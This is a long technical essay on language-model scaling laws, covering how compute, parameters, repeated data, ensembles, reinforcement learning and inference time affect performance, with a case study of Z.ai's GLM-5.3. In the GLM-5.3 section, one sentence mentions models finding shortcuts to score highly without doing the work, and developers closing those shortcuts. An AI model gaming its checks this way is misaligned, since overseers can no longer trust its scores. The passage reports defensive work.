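Guo (2024), in *More Compute Is What You Need*, goes further and proposes that performance depends mostly on total compute, whatever the split between parameters and tokens. Guo measures performance in bits per character (BPC), the average number of bits it takes to encode each character of a text using the model's predictions. Fewer is better, and unlike loss per token, the measure allows comparisons between models that divide text into tokens differently. For released models from the Falcon, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Yi families, Guo finds a straight line over more than three orders of magnitude of compute:

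BPC = 0.572 − 0.031 log C,

where C is here the number of parameters in billions times the number of tokens in trillions. Guo also notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B performs about as well as its Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, after similar amounts of training compute.

Guo calls the results preliminary and notes that the line doesn't account for data quality. It probably also fails at extreme ratios, such as a model with under a million parameters trained on a quadrillion tokens. Guo adds that compression may not measure everything models can do. Apart from Guo's points, the line can't continue forever, because it would eventually reach zero bits per character.

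A bigger problem is that these were not controlled experiments. The developers chose model sizes and amounts of text that they expected to work well, so the sample contains few bad splits. The models also differ in their data and methods. Guo does not test whether an equation with separate terms for N and D would fit the same models better. The isoFLOP experiments, which deliberately varied the split, found valleys, whereas Guo's hypothesis implies flat lines.

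### How much a bad split wastes

Guo's line and the valleys can both be right if most released models are fairly close to the best split. A simplified version of the scaling equation, with both exponents set to 0.35, shows how close they have to be. At the best split, limited model size and limited data each account for half of the reducible loss, and that loss shrinks as C^(−0.175).

Doubling the model from its best size and halving the tokens keeps compute the same. The larger size divides the half of the loss due to limited size by 2^0.35, or 1.27, and the smaller dataset multiplies the half due to limited data by 1.27. Together the two parts come to 1.03 times their original total. To make up for the extra 3%, the larger model needs 1.03^(1/0.175) times as much compute, or about 18% more. The same is true of a model half the best size trained on twice the tokens.

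| Model too large or too small by a factor of | Reducible loss multiplied by | Compute needed compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.03 | 1.18 times |
| 4 | 1.12 | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 1.34 | 5.4 times |
| 100 | 2.6 | about 240 times |

On a chart whose logarithmic axis covers a thousandfold range of compute, an 18% waste moves a model sideways by about 2% of the width, too little to notice among models with different data and methods. A 5.4-fold waste moves it by about a quarter of the width. Compute therefore predicts loss well near the best split but badly far from it.

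*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for tests in which models write out their answers. An equation using only compute predicted results about as well as one using parameters and tokens. The paper calls the compute law an "optimal-allocation shadow" of the parameter-and-token law. The penalty for dividing compute badly between parameters and tokens is likewise negligible at first, but it can grow to orders of magnitude of extra compute.

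The corrected equation changes the comparison between the two Llama models. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2×10²³ FLOP. The equation puts the best model size for that much compute at about 81 billion parameters. The 70B model was close to that size, but the 8B model was only about a tenth of it. The 8B model should therefore have done only as well as a run that used less than a fifth of the compute but divided it well between model size and data. If both models had used the same training recipe, the 70B model should have been clearly ahead.

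Llama 3 was the later generation, so better data and methods may have made up the difference. The equation may also underestimate the performance of models trained on so many tokens per parameter, a ratio far outside the range of the experiments behind it. We can't tell these explanations apart by comparing two models from different generations.

Some kinds of training may have no intermediate model size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) studied the adaptation of BERT, an older pre-trained language model, to searching documents. According to the usual additive equation, the best choice was the medium-sized BERT with about 41,200 training examples. A larger version with about 21,700 examples used 8% more compute and had a lower error, 0.690 against 0.720. The paper's preferred equation multiplies the effects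 of size and data. With compute fixed, the loss in that equation generally keeps falling in one direction, here towards larger models. But the compute budget covers only the adaptation. The larger BERT probably took more compute to pre-train, so the total amounts may have been quite unequal.

### Knowledge, reasoning and code

The best split also depends on what the model is supposed to be good at. Developers can add parameters to a mixture-of-experts model without adding many operations. In 2021 Google researchers built one, the Switch Transformer, from an earlier model, T5. With the same number of operations per token, it did better than T5 on most tasks. But among models that predicted text equally well, the Switch Transformer was relatively strong on factual questions and relatively weak on reasoning. The extra parameters seem to have helped more with remembering facts than with reasoning.

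Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study that found the advantage of such designs shrinks as models get larger. They add that the study may have underestimated the benefit because it trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had done.

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues ran isoFLOP experiments on separate skills. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, and measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers in 19 datasets of factual questions and programming tasks. They formed their hypotheses on one group of datasets and checked them on another, to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. At a fixed budget, the best model for factual questions was larger than the best model for general text, while the best model for code was smaller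 and trained on more tokens. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore have different strengths without either being better overall.

The training data contained about 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code, which might have caused the difference. Roberts and colleagues therefore changed the proportions and trained 16 models on each new mix at the smallest budget. More code in the mix moved the best split for code towards larger models, so the proportions mattered. But knowledge still needed more parameters when they compared the two skills at equal shares of relevant data. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* cites a measurement consistent with this, that language models store roughly 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 8 billion parameters could hold about 2 gigabytes of facts, however long the model trained.

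At the smallest budget, the best model size for a given skill varied by almost 50% between data mixes, and by more than 30% depending on which text researchers used to measure loss. At the three largest budgets, the choice of text had a smaller effect, but still changed the best size by more than 10%. If the simplified equation also applied to individual skills, a model 50% too large would waste little compute, since a 6% larger budget would make up for the error. The data mix mattered more than these differences in size. Adding code to the training data improved results on the code tests by more than moving up to the next compute budget did with the original mix.

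### Training small models for longer

Since 2023 many developers have deliberately departed from the best split. As *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it, since a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token.

Under the simplified equation, a model half the best size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. That takes 25% more training compute, but the smaller model needs half as many operations per token in use. Its total compute, including training, falls below the larger model's once it has processed about 1.5 times as many tokens for users as the larger model would have needed for training. For a model like Chinchilla, that is about 2.1 trillion tokens, which a popular service could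 reach quickly.

A model a quarter of the best size needs about 16 times as many tokens and four times the training compute to reach the same loss. Below about one-seventh of the best size, the loss from limited size alone exceeds the whole reducible loss of the best-size model, so no amount of extra text or compute can make up the difference unless the recipe also improves.

Nikhil Sardana and colleagues calculated this trade-off by adding the expected cost of use to Hoffmann and colleagues' calculation. With enough expected use, the best choice was a smaller model trained for longer. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the calculation originally relied on the badly fitted constants rather than new training runs, so its exact recommendations are doubtful. Samir Gadre and colleagues trained many models well beyond the usual ratio of training data to model size, and found that their loss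 remained predictable.

Developers have taken this a long way:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 billion active, 355 billion total | 23 trillion | 719 active, 65 total |
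| GLM-5 | 40 billion active, 744 billion total | 28.5 trillion | 713 active, 38 total |

For mixture-of-experts models like GLM-5, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on which parameters one counts. GLM-5's ratio is about 36 times Chinchilla's if one counts only active parameters, but less than twice Chinchilla's if one counts all of them, and the total may matter more for storing facts. Hoffmann and colleagues' equation describes dense models, so it can't be used to decide between the two counts.

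Guo's hypothesis also supports training small models for a long time, but it implies that the smaller model would take no extra compute to train. The isoFLOP results imply that developers use more compute in training and recover it later. A quarter-size model that took four times the compute to train would appear well to the right, on a chart of training compute, of a model with the same loss whose compute was split well between size and data.

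## Experiments that fix the data and add compute

In an isoFLOP experiment, a model that processes more tokens also reads more text, so its better predictions may be due to the text. Researchers can remove that explanation by keeping the text fixed. Let U be the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes over them (often called epochs), and M the number of separately trained models whose predictions a developer combines. Each model processes D = UR tokens, so training takes about

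C ≈ 6NURM.

When the data U is fixed, compute can rise only through larger models, more passes over the same data, or more models. If loss on new text still falls, the added compute does more than let a model read more text.

### How much repeated text is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. For the same compute, training on up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as training on only fresh text. Further passes helped less and less, and after about 40, another pass brought no improvement.

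They captured this by replacing D in Hoffmann and colleagues' equation with an effective number of tokens,

D_eff = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))],

where R* is a fitted constant that controls how fast repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, for example, four passes over 100 billion tokens count as 372 billion fresh tokens. Forty passes count as 1.49 trillion, although the model processes 4 trillion, and no number of passes can count for more than 1.6 trillion. So compute keeps some value after the first reading, but only up to a limit.

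Muennighoff and colleagues treated parameters similarly, so that each extra parameter helps less once the model is large for its dataset. They concluded that developers short of text should train smaller models for more passes. In one comparison, with 25 billion unique tokens and about 9×10²¹ FLOP, a model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 passes reached a loss of 2.359, while one with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 passes reached 2.376.

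Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trace that advice to how Muennighoff and colleagues chose their basic constants. They had taken them from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and these constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs. Constants fitted to those single-pass runs explained 99%. With the new constants, extra parameters lost hardly any value, and the advice reversed to favour larger models and fewer passes.

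### When extra compute makes a model worse

D_eff never falls as passes increase, so an equation built on it can't describe overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace and colleagues measured this by training hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. They then compared each loss with the one Hoffmann and colleagues' equation would give if every token were new. The gap widened with more passes, larger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest correction adds one term to the equation:

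P·(R − 1)·N/U,

where P is a fitted constant. A repeated token therefore has two effects. It still reduces the loss from limited data, but it also adds to the penalty.

P depends on the training recipe, especially on weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter stays far from zero only if training on the data keeps moving it away, which makes it harder for the model to memorise accidental details. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. But it made models trained on a single pass over the data worse at every compute budget, so the stronger setting helps only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

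For several budgets, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that their fitted equation predicted would be best under each setting. These are the results with 250 million unique tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Training compute | Perplexity, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity, weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3×10¹⁸ FLOP | 23.38 (350 million parameters, 6 passes) | 22.93 (350 million, 6 passes) |
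| 5×10¹⁸ FLOP | 22.91 (700 million, 5 passes) | 21.66 (550 million, 6 passes) |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 23.13 (3 billion, 2 passes) | 20.34 (1 billion, 6 passes) |

With the text held fixed, doubling the compute from 5×10¹⁸ FLOP made predictions slightly worse under the usual weight decay and clearly better under the stronger one. The 3-billion-parameter model was larger than any in the original fit, so a different size might have avoided the decline. Even so, the benefit of extra compute depended heavily on the weight decay.

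### Training without a compute limit

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with a fixed set of text and unlimited compute. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. With the ordinary recipe, too many passes over the text raised the loss, and so did too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each.

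They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and passes together for each size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Now every increase in size lowered the loss, which followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. Doubling the model roughly halves the distance to 3.43. At 1.4 billion parameters, only about 0.035 of that distance is left, so a much larger model would do no harm but would barely help.

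Combining models worked better. In an ensemble, each model starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order, and the developer averages their outputs. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Drawing on earlier theory, Kim and colleagues suggest that text often contains several clues that would each be enough for a good prediction, and that a single model tends to learn one of them while separately trained models learn different ones. This may also be why members of a large ensemble worked best when trained for more passes, with less weight decay, than a model meant to work alone. Some overfitting in each member can be useful if the members overfit in different ways.

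| Recipe, on 200 million unique tokens | Lowest loss | Gain, as a multiple of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (best found) | 3.75 | 1 |
| Tuned weight decay, one ever-larger model (estimated limit) | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Tuned weight decay, ever more and ever-larger models (estimated limit) | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The last column shows how many times more text the ordinary recipe would need for the same loss. The two limits are extrapolations. The 3.43 comes from fitting three constants to only four model sizes, though it moved by at most 0.02 when Kim and colleagues repeated the runs with other random seeds. An ensemble they actually trained, made of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did nearly as well, matching the loss the ordinary recipe would reach with 3.75 times as much text. Gains were similar with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

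Making up for missing text this way takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the recipe for ensembles implies, training took about 1.3×10²⁰ FLOP. One pass over the same text with a 10-million-parameter model, the size Chinchilla's ratio suggests, would take about 1.2×10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 11,000 times less.

The final model doesn't have to be large to get most of the benefit. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of that size by training it on a mixture of the original text and text the ensemble generated. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained in the usual way, so it kept 83% of the gain. When a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text instead, the new model still matched the 3.43 limit. The distilled models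 had no more parameters and no more human text than the model at 3.57, but producing them took far more computation.

Kim and colleagues chose their recipes by loss alone and looked at other tests only at the end. On three sets of science and common-sense questions, the best ensemble did about 9% better on average than the best model without the extra weight decay. They also continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. That comparison favors the ensemble, because the larger run kept its original settings, while smaller batches alone had raised the 4-billion-token result from 30.6% to 34.5%.

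There is some theoretical reason to expect the gains from ensembles to follow a regular pattern. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) analyses a simplified learning problem with fixed data and model size. In that problem, if the developer divides compute well between training longer and training more models, the loss falls towards a limit as a power of compute. To divide it well, the developer should increase the number of models at least as fast as the training time of each. In the paper's language-model experiments, averaging the models also delayed the point at which further training did harm.

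### Larger models, more passes and more models together

Q Labs, a research company, has gone furthest in turning these findings into a rule for spending compute. In October 2026 Ethan Baron and colleagues there published a scaling law for fixed datasets, which Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, explain and extrapolate. It has five terms:

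L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ − [F/(N^ν·U^ε·R^ρ)]·(1 − 1/M)^μ.

The first three terms, from Hoffmann and colleagues, are the floor, the loss from limited model size and the loss from limited training, where UR is the number of tokens processed. The fourth, from Lovelace and colleagues, is an overfitting penalty that is zero for a single pass and grows with further passes and with the size of the model relative to the data. The fifth subtracts the gain from an ensemble of M models. This gain is proportional to 1 − 1/M, so it is zero for one model, half its ceiling for two and 90% of it for ten, and it approaches the ceiling as M grows. The ceiling, F/(N^ν·U^ε·R^ρ), depends on the size of the models, the size of the dataset and the number of passes.

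The equation doesn't include weight decay, but its usefulness at high compute depends on how weight decay is set. Earlier laws for repeated data came from runs that used the same weight decay at every scale, and in those laws more compute eventually raises the loss. Baron and colleagues fitted separate power laws for the best weight decay and the best learning rate, based on the number of unique tokens, the model size and the number of passes over the data. The best weight decay rises steeply with both model size and passes. At 16 times the compute used in the fit, settings from these power laws came within 0.01 of the best loss, while each of the older rules of thumb missed in at least one of the directions tested.

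Each run also produces an ensemble. In the second half of training, the learning rate rises and falls once per pass, and the developer saves a snapshot of the model at each low point, then averages the snapshots' predictions. This lowers loss without extra training compute, although using the ensemble means running every snapshot. Part of the apparent return to compute in this work therefore comes from a better recipe.

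Vegesna and colleagues extrapolate the law to 5 trillion unique tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, about 15,000 times the pre-training compute of GLM-5. The predicted best parameter count is roughly 1.7 quadrillion, nearly 7,000 times the 250 billion that Chinchilla's ratio would give, and it is still rising with compute. Five trillion tokens is 100,000 times the 50 million in their example of how the weight-decay rule works, and the check at 16 times the fitted compute is little evidence that the law holds over such a large jump.

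The factor of 7,000 also overstates the difference from earlier work, because it compares models with very different compute budgets. A model with 250 billion parameters needs only 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP for one pass over 5 trillion tokens, about 13,000 times less than 10²⁹ FLOP. Given 10²⁹ FLOP and unlimited fresh text, the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' equation puts the best size at about 35 trillion parameters, which leaves a factor of about 50 to explain.

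The 1.7 quadrillion parameters are the total across all the models in the ensemble. If each model needed its own training run, 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough for only about two passes over the text, but Vegesna and colleagues have the models make several. The total therefore probably includes snapshots, which add parameters without adding training compute.

The approach seems to work outside ordinary text. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, also from Q Labs, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) used one repeated-data recipe for molecules, DNA and crystal structures. A single run matched models trained with each field's baseline method on up to 56 times as much unique data for molecules, and up to 24 times as much for DNA and crystal structures.

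### Why another law puts a limit on model size

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that with fixed data the best model size stops growing however much compute is available. They write the loss as

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token equal probability. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the loss between E and L₀. The first two parts of h represent a model that is too small and training that is too short, and the third is overfitting. More training removes the second part entirely. The first then falls as the model grows while the third rises, so there is a best size,

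N_best = (αa·U^δ/(γc))^(1/(α+γ)).

A larger model does worse than this even with unlimited compute. Extra parameters can raise L, but extra passes over the data cannot, because L is the lowest loss reached at any point in training.

One reason for the disagreement is that the training methods differ. Bryant and Liu state that a fit holds only for one training method, including its regularisation. They used a weight decay of 0.1 for all their language models, which had at most 28.8 million parameters, and none for their handwritten-digit classifiers. Kim and colleagues also found a best model size when they kept weight decay at 0.1, but it disappeared, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters, when they tuned weight decay for each size. A limit that appears under fixed weight decay may therefore be due more to the weight decay than to the data.

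The two laws also differ in what they count and how they treat overfitting. N_best is the size of a single model, while the total that Q Labs extrapolates can grow by adding models to the ensemble. Baron and colleagues' overfitting penalty disappears if the model reads the text only once, so with enough compute, training a huge model for very few passes can avoid it. In Bryant and Liu's law, the penalty depends only on parameters and unique data, and a sufficiently large model overfits even on a single pass.

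The fitted constants show how much the result depends on these choices. Bryant and Liu also fitted their law to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, and with those constants the best size for 0.8 billion unique tokens is about 600 million parameters. At 5 trillion tokens, the same formula gives roughly 320 billion parameters, about 1/5,000 of the Q Labs total. Neither the 320 billion figure nor the Q Labs total is very reliable, because both are extrapolated far beyond any experiment.

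The evidence for a limit is weaker in Bryant and Liu's own language models, which they trained on simple children's stories. The fitted γ is only 0.032, so a model ten times larger has an overfitting term just 8% higher. With 2.2 million unique tokens, the fitted constants put the best size at about 450 million parameters, 16 times larger than any model they trained on the stories. Changing γ alone within its margin of error moves that figure from about 140 million to 13 billion. In their experiments on fluid flow, γ was zero to three decimal places, which implies no best size. The clearest evidence for a limit comes from the digit classifiers, whose performance on the full set of 60,000 images peaked at around 250,000 parameters, but these were trained without weight decay.

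So the experiments suggest that fixed data limits how low the loss can go, but they don't establish that it limits the useful size of a model. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss can fall no lower than 3.17 on 200 million tokens, far above the limit of about 1.9 they estimate for unlimited text. Bryant and Liu's law also has a floor that only more unique data can lower.

### Compute as a substitute for text

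These experiments refute the cost reading if it means that compute helps only by letting a model read more text. Kim and colleagues' distilled model is the hardest result for it to explain, because the model is the same size as an ordinary one and was trained on the same human text, but predicts better. A defender can correctly answer that the training procedure was different, and that procedure was always on the list of real causes. But extra compute always comes with some change in procedure, so this answer would protect the cost reading from every possible experiment.

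The results from ordinary recipes are harder to reconcile with the view that compute is an independent cause of capability. At the usual weight decay, more passes over the data and more parameters eventually stopped helping, so it matters how developers use compute. Under the better recipes, extra compute did help, but only up to a limit. Kim and colleagues estimate that unlimited compute would have about the same effect as five times as much text.

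Within that bound, developers can use more compute to make up for having less data. Bryant and Liu give an example in which a developer with a fixed budget pays for both unique data and compute. When data cost about as much as web text, relative to compute, the best plan is to make about three passes over the data. When data cost a thousand times more, as expert labels might, the best plan is to buy less than a hundredth as much and make about 1,250 passes. Bryant and Liu invented the overfitting constants for the example. Even with the extra passes, compute is far from a perfect substitute for data, since the loss is 2.66 in the second case and 2.14 in the first.

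These gains depended on combining more compute with a different recipe, so it would be a mistake to divide the credit between them. Strong weight decay made Lovelace and colleagues' models worse when they trained for a single pass over the data, but better when there was enough compute for several passes. Without strong weight decay, the extra compute was wasted. A developer who tested either change alone could reasonably have concluded that it was useless.

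## Experiments that add compute after pre-training or during use

In the experiments described so far, models mostly learned to predict existing text. Developers can also use compute after pre-training, to teach the model to carry out tasks, or while someone is using it. In both cases the model generates much of the text it works with, so the amount of compute no longer depends only on the model's size and a fixed collection of text.

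### How reinforcement learning uses compute

In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and the model attempts it, usually several times. A checker scores each attempt, for instance by running the program's tests. The optimizer then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The cycle repeats with the adjusted model.

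Generating a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters, and learning from it takes about another 6N, as in pre-training. With J tasks, G attempts at each and T tokens per attempt,

C ≈ 8N·J·G·T.

This leaves out the checker and the attention step, which can take a lot of compute when attempts are long. Generation accounts for a quarter of these operations but often takes most of the time, because the model produces tokens one at a time.

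A developer can double C here by doubling the number of attempts, without adding any tasks or human text. Compute produces the tokens generated in those attempts. Someone who favours the cost reading could count these tokens as data, and C would again equal a constant times parameters and tokens, but attributing the improvement to the tokens would not rule out compute as a cause.

How much an attempt can teach depends on the task's difficulty. If the score is only pass or fail, and the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average

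H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is one half, 0.08 bits when p is one in a hundred, and zero when the model always passes or always fails. Compute used on impossible or trivial tasks therefore teaches nothing through the score, and the developer needs a supply of tasks that the model can sometimes do.

### What sets the ceiling

Devvrit Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) to study how results depend on compute and recipe. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured R, the pass rate on similar problems kept out of training, and fitted the curve

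R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate before training and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has achieved half of the possible gain, and B controls how quickly it achieves the rest. If B were 1, the model would achieve 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times.

The curve is less different from the one for pre-training than its S shape on a logarithmic axis suggests. At high compute, the remaining gap to A shrinks roughly as C^(−B), so both curves approach a limit along a power law. In pre-training, though, the limit comes mainly from the unpredictability of text, while in Khatri and colleagues' runs it depended partly on the recipe:

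| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Formula for turning scores into parameter updates | Ceiling |
| Numerical precision in the network's last layer | Ceiling |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling |
| Longer attempts | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| How to average the loss over tokens and attempts | Speed |
| How to normalise the scores | Speed |
| Order and selection of problems | Speed |

Using more precise numbers in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fit, no amount of extra compute would have brought the less precise version to 0.61. Higher precision probably helped because the software for generating attempts and the software for learning from them calculate slightly different probabilities, and more precise numbers reduce the difference.

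Within a good recipe, compute reliably predicted results. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve of performance against compute to the first half of a run lasting 100,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half well. Results also depended on the model. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the smaller model's final result with about a sixth of the compute. Some recipes performed better than others with little compute but levelled off at lower performance, so a developer who chose between them using short runs could pick the wrong one.

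Because Khatri and colleagues counted GPU-hours rather than operations, some of the gains in speed may have come from using the chips more efficiently rather than from learning more per operation. This matters less for the ceilings, because a ceiling is the level the curve approaches however long training takes.

### GLM-5.3 against GLM-5.2

Among commercial models, the closest to a controlled comparison is between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Jie Tang, a founder of Z.ai, called the comparison a controlled experiment in an essay he posted on 19 August 2026, of which 张 gives the fullest account in *智谱创始人唐杰聊Scaling Law*. Both models have the same architecture and 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. GLM-5.3 had about one extra month of reinforcement learning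 on long tasks. It scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, compared with 53 for GLM-5.2.

Z.ai's own results show how uneven the gains were:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| AutomationBench (automating work tasks) | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
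| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| HLE (expert exam questions, with tools) | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 23.8 | 28.5 |

Some outside evidence supports the gains in coding. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects.

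The comparison shows that two models can have the same N and the same pre-training text and still differ greatly in what they can do. It is unclear how much of the difference came from compute, because Z.ai also changed the tasks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* quotes the company as crediting "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". An environment is a simulated workplace in which the model attempts a task. *智谱发布GLM-5.3 后训练Scaling提升智能上界* (可, 2026) reports that Z.ai used tens of times as many long-task environments for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2.

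The training method seems to have changed less. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai scaled up the recipe it had used for GLM-5.2. That recipe trains the model on each attempt as it finishes, without waiting for a whole batch, and splits the record of a long attempt into shorter, compacted segments. The extra month is only a rough measure of the added compute, which also depends on how many chips Z.ai used.

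To separate the causes, Z.ai would have needed at least two more runs from the same starting model. One would use the extra compute on the old environments, and the other would use the new environments with the old amount of compute. I suspect neither run would have achieved most of the gain. A model that already passes most of the old tasks has little left to learn from them, and a large set of new tasks helps little without enough compute for the model to attempt them.

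The environments were partly produced with compute. Z.ai's launch post, which Latent Space quotes, describes software agents that collect patterns from real work and turn them into tasks, some of which would take an experienced engineer several days. One example is to find what is slowing down a system for training AI models, fix it and show that the results are still correct. Another agent attempts each task to confirm that it is solvable. Z.ai also generates some of the checkers automatically, without showing the generator the reference solution, and uses the model's attempts to find and close shortcuts that would let it score highly without doing the work. Adding compute is therefore harder to distinguish from adding data than it was for web text.

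The choice of tests may also make the result look better than it is. Interconnects notes that scores on indexes like Artificial Analysis's affect Z.ai's share price, and that AI companies commonly buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. It still considers the scores real, but expects GLM-5.3 to be narrower than its largest American rivals. That expectation fits the table, where the gains differ widely between tests. Z.ai later released GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026, according to 星海情报局's *AI用上“聚能环”，一节更比六节强？* (2026).

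### Tang on parameters and computation

In his essay, Tang mainly argues against judging models by their number of parameters. He writes that "parameter count is only meaningful alongside three others": the amount of data, where the developer uses compute, and who will run the model and under what conditions. He thinks the whole field took a detour when it followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice and raced to a trillion parameters.

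In Tang's view, Hoffmann and colleagues' correction did not settle the matter for long, because developers can use less compute to serve a popular model if they train a smaller one for longer. He cites Llama-2-7B, with about 290 training tokens per parameter, and Gemma-2-9B, with about 889.

Mixture-of-experts designs raise a further problem because "size" can mean either total parameters or the parameters active for each token. Tang thinks total parameters determine how many facts a model can store, including obscure ones, while the ability to reason through many steps depends on the number of active parameters and how many layers of useful calculation each token passes through. Finding a security flaw may take twenty or more steps, each depending on the last. He argues that storing more facts does little for a task like that once a model is large enough to hold the relevant knowledge.

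He draws on Roberts and colleagues' finding that factual questions favour larger models. He also draws on evidence that, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, adding total parameters can weaken reasoning, while activating more experts improves it. The Switch Transformer's relative strength on factual questions fits this pattern. But Roberts and colleagues compared facts with code, which is only one kind of reasoning.

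GLM-5.3 isn't a test of this theory of what parameters do, because its total and active parameter counts stayed the same. It does support the weaker claim that parameter count alone is misleading. Interconnects points out that GLM-5.3 is about a third the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, yet beats it on many tests. Tang chose to extend post-training because it had the most room for improvement. He doesn't conclude that pre-training is finished, and says that Z.ai may next change pre-training or the stage between pre-training and post-training.

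### Adding compute while the model is in use

Inference compute gives a cleaner test, because a developer can change it while keeping the parameters, training data and training recipe the same. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of reasoning, making several attempts, or working on a task for hours. The model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before producing each token. But it can write down an intermediate result, read it back, and continue the calculation for as long as the developer allows.

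Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on the 869 tasks of ExploitGym, a security test, with two time limits. Z.ai assumed a standard speed of 115 tokens per second when counting time, so the limits correspond to at most about 830,000 and 2.5 million tokens per task.

| | Solved in 2 hours | Solved in 6 hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 39 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 24% |
| Highest result in Z.ai's comparison | 216 | 293 | 36% |

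GLM-5.3 solved about a quarter more tasks when its time limit was tripled. Nothing else about the model changed, so the extra compute had an effect of its own. But GLM-5.3 solved 2.7 times as many tasks in two hours as GLM-5.2 did in six, so tripling the time helped much less than better training did. The comparison between models is a little less certain than the one between time limits, because Z.ai's notes describe the exact test conditions for GLM-5.3 and two rivals but not for GLM-5.2.

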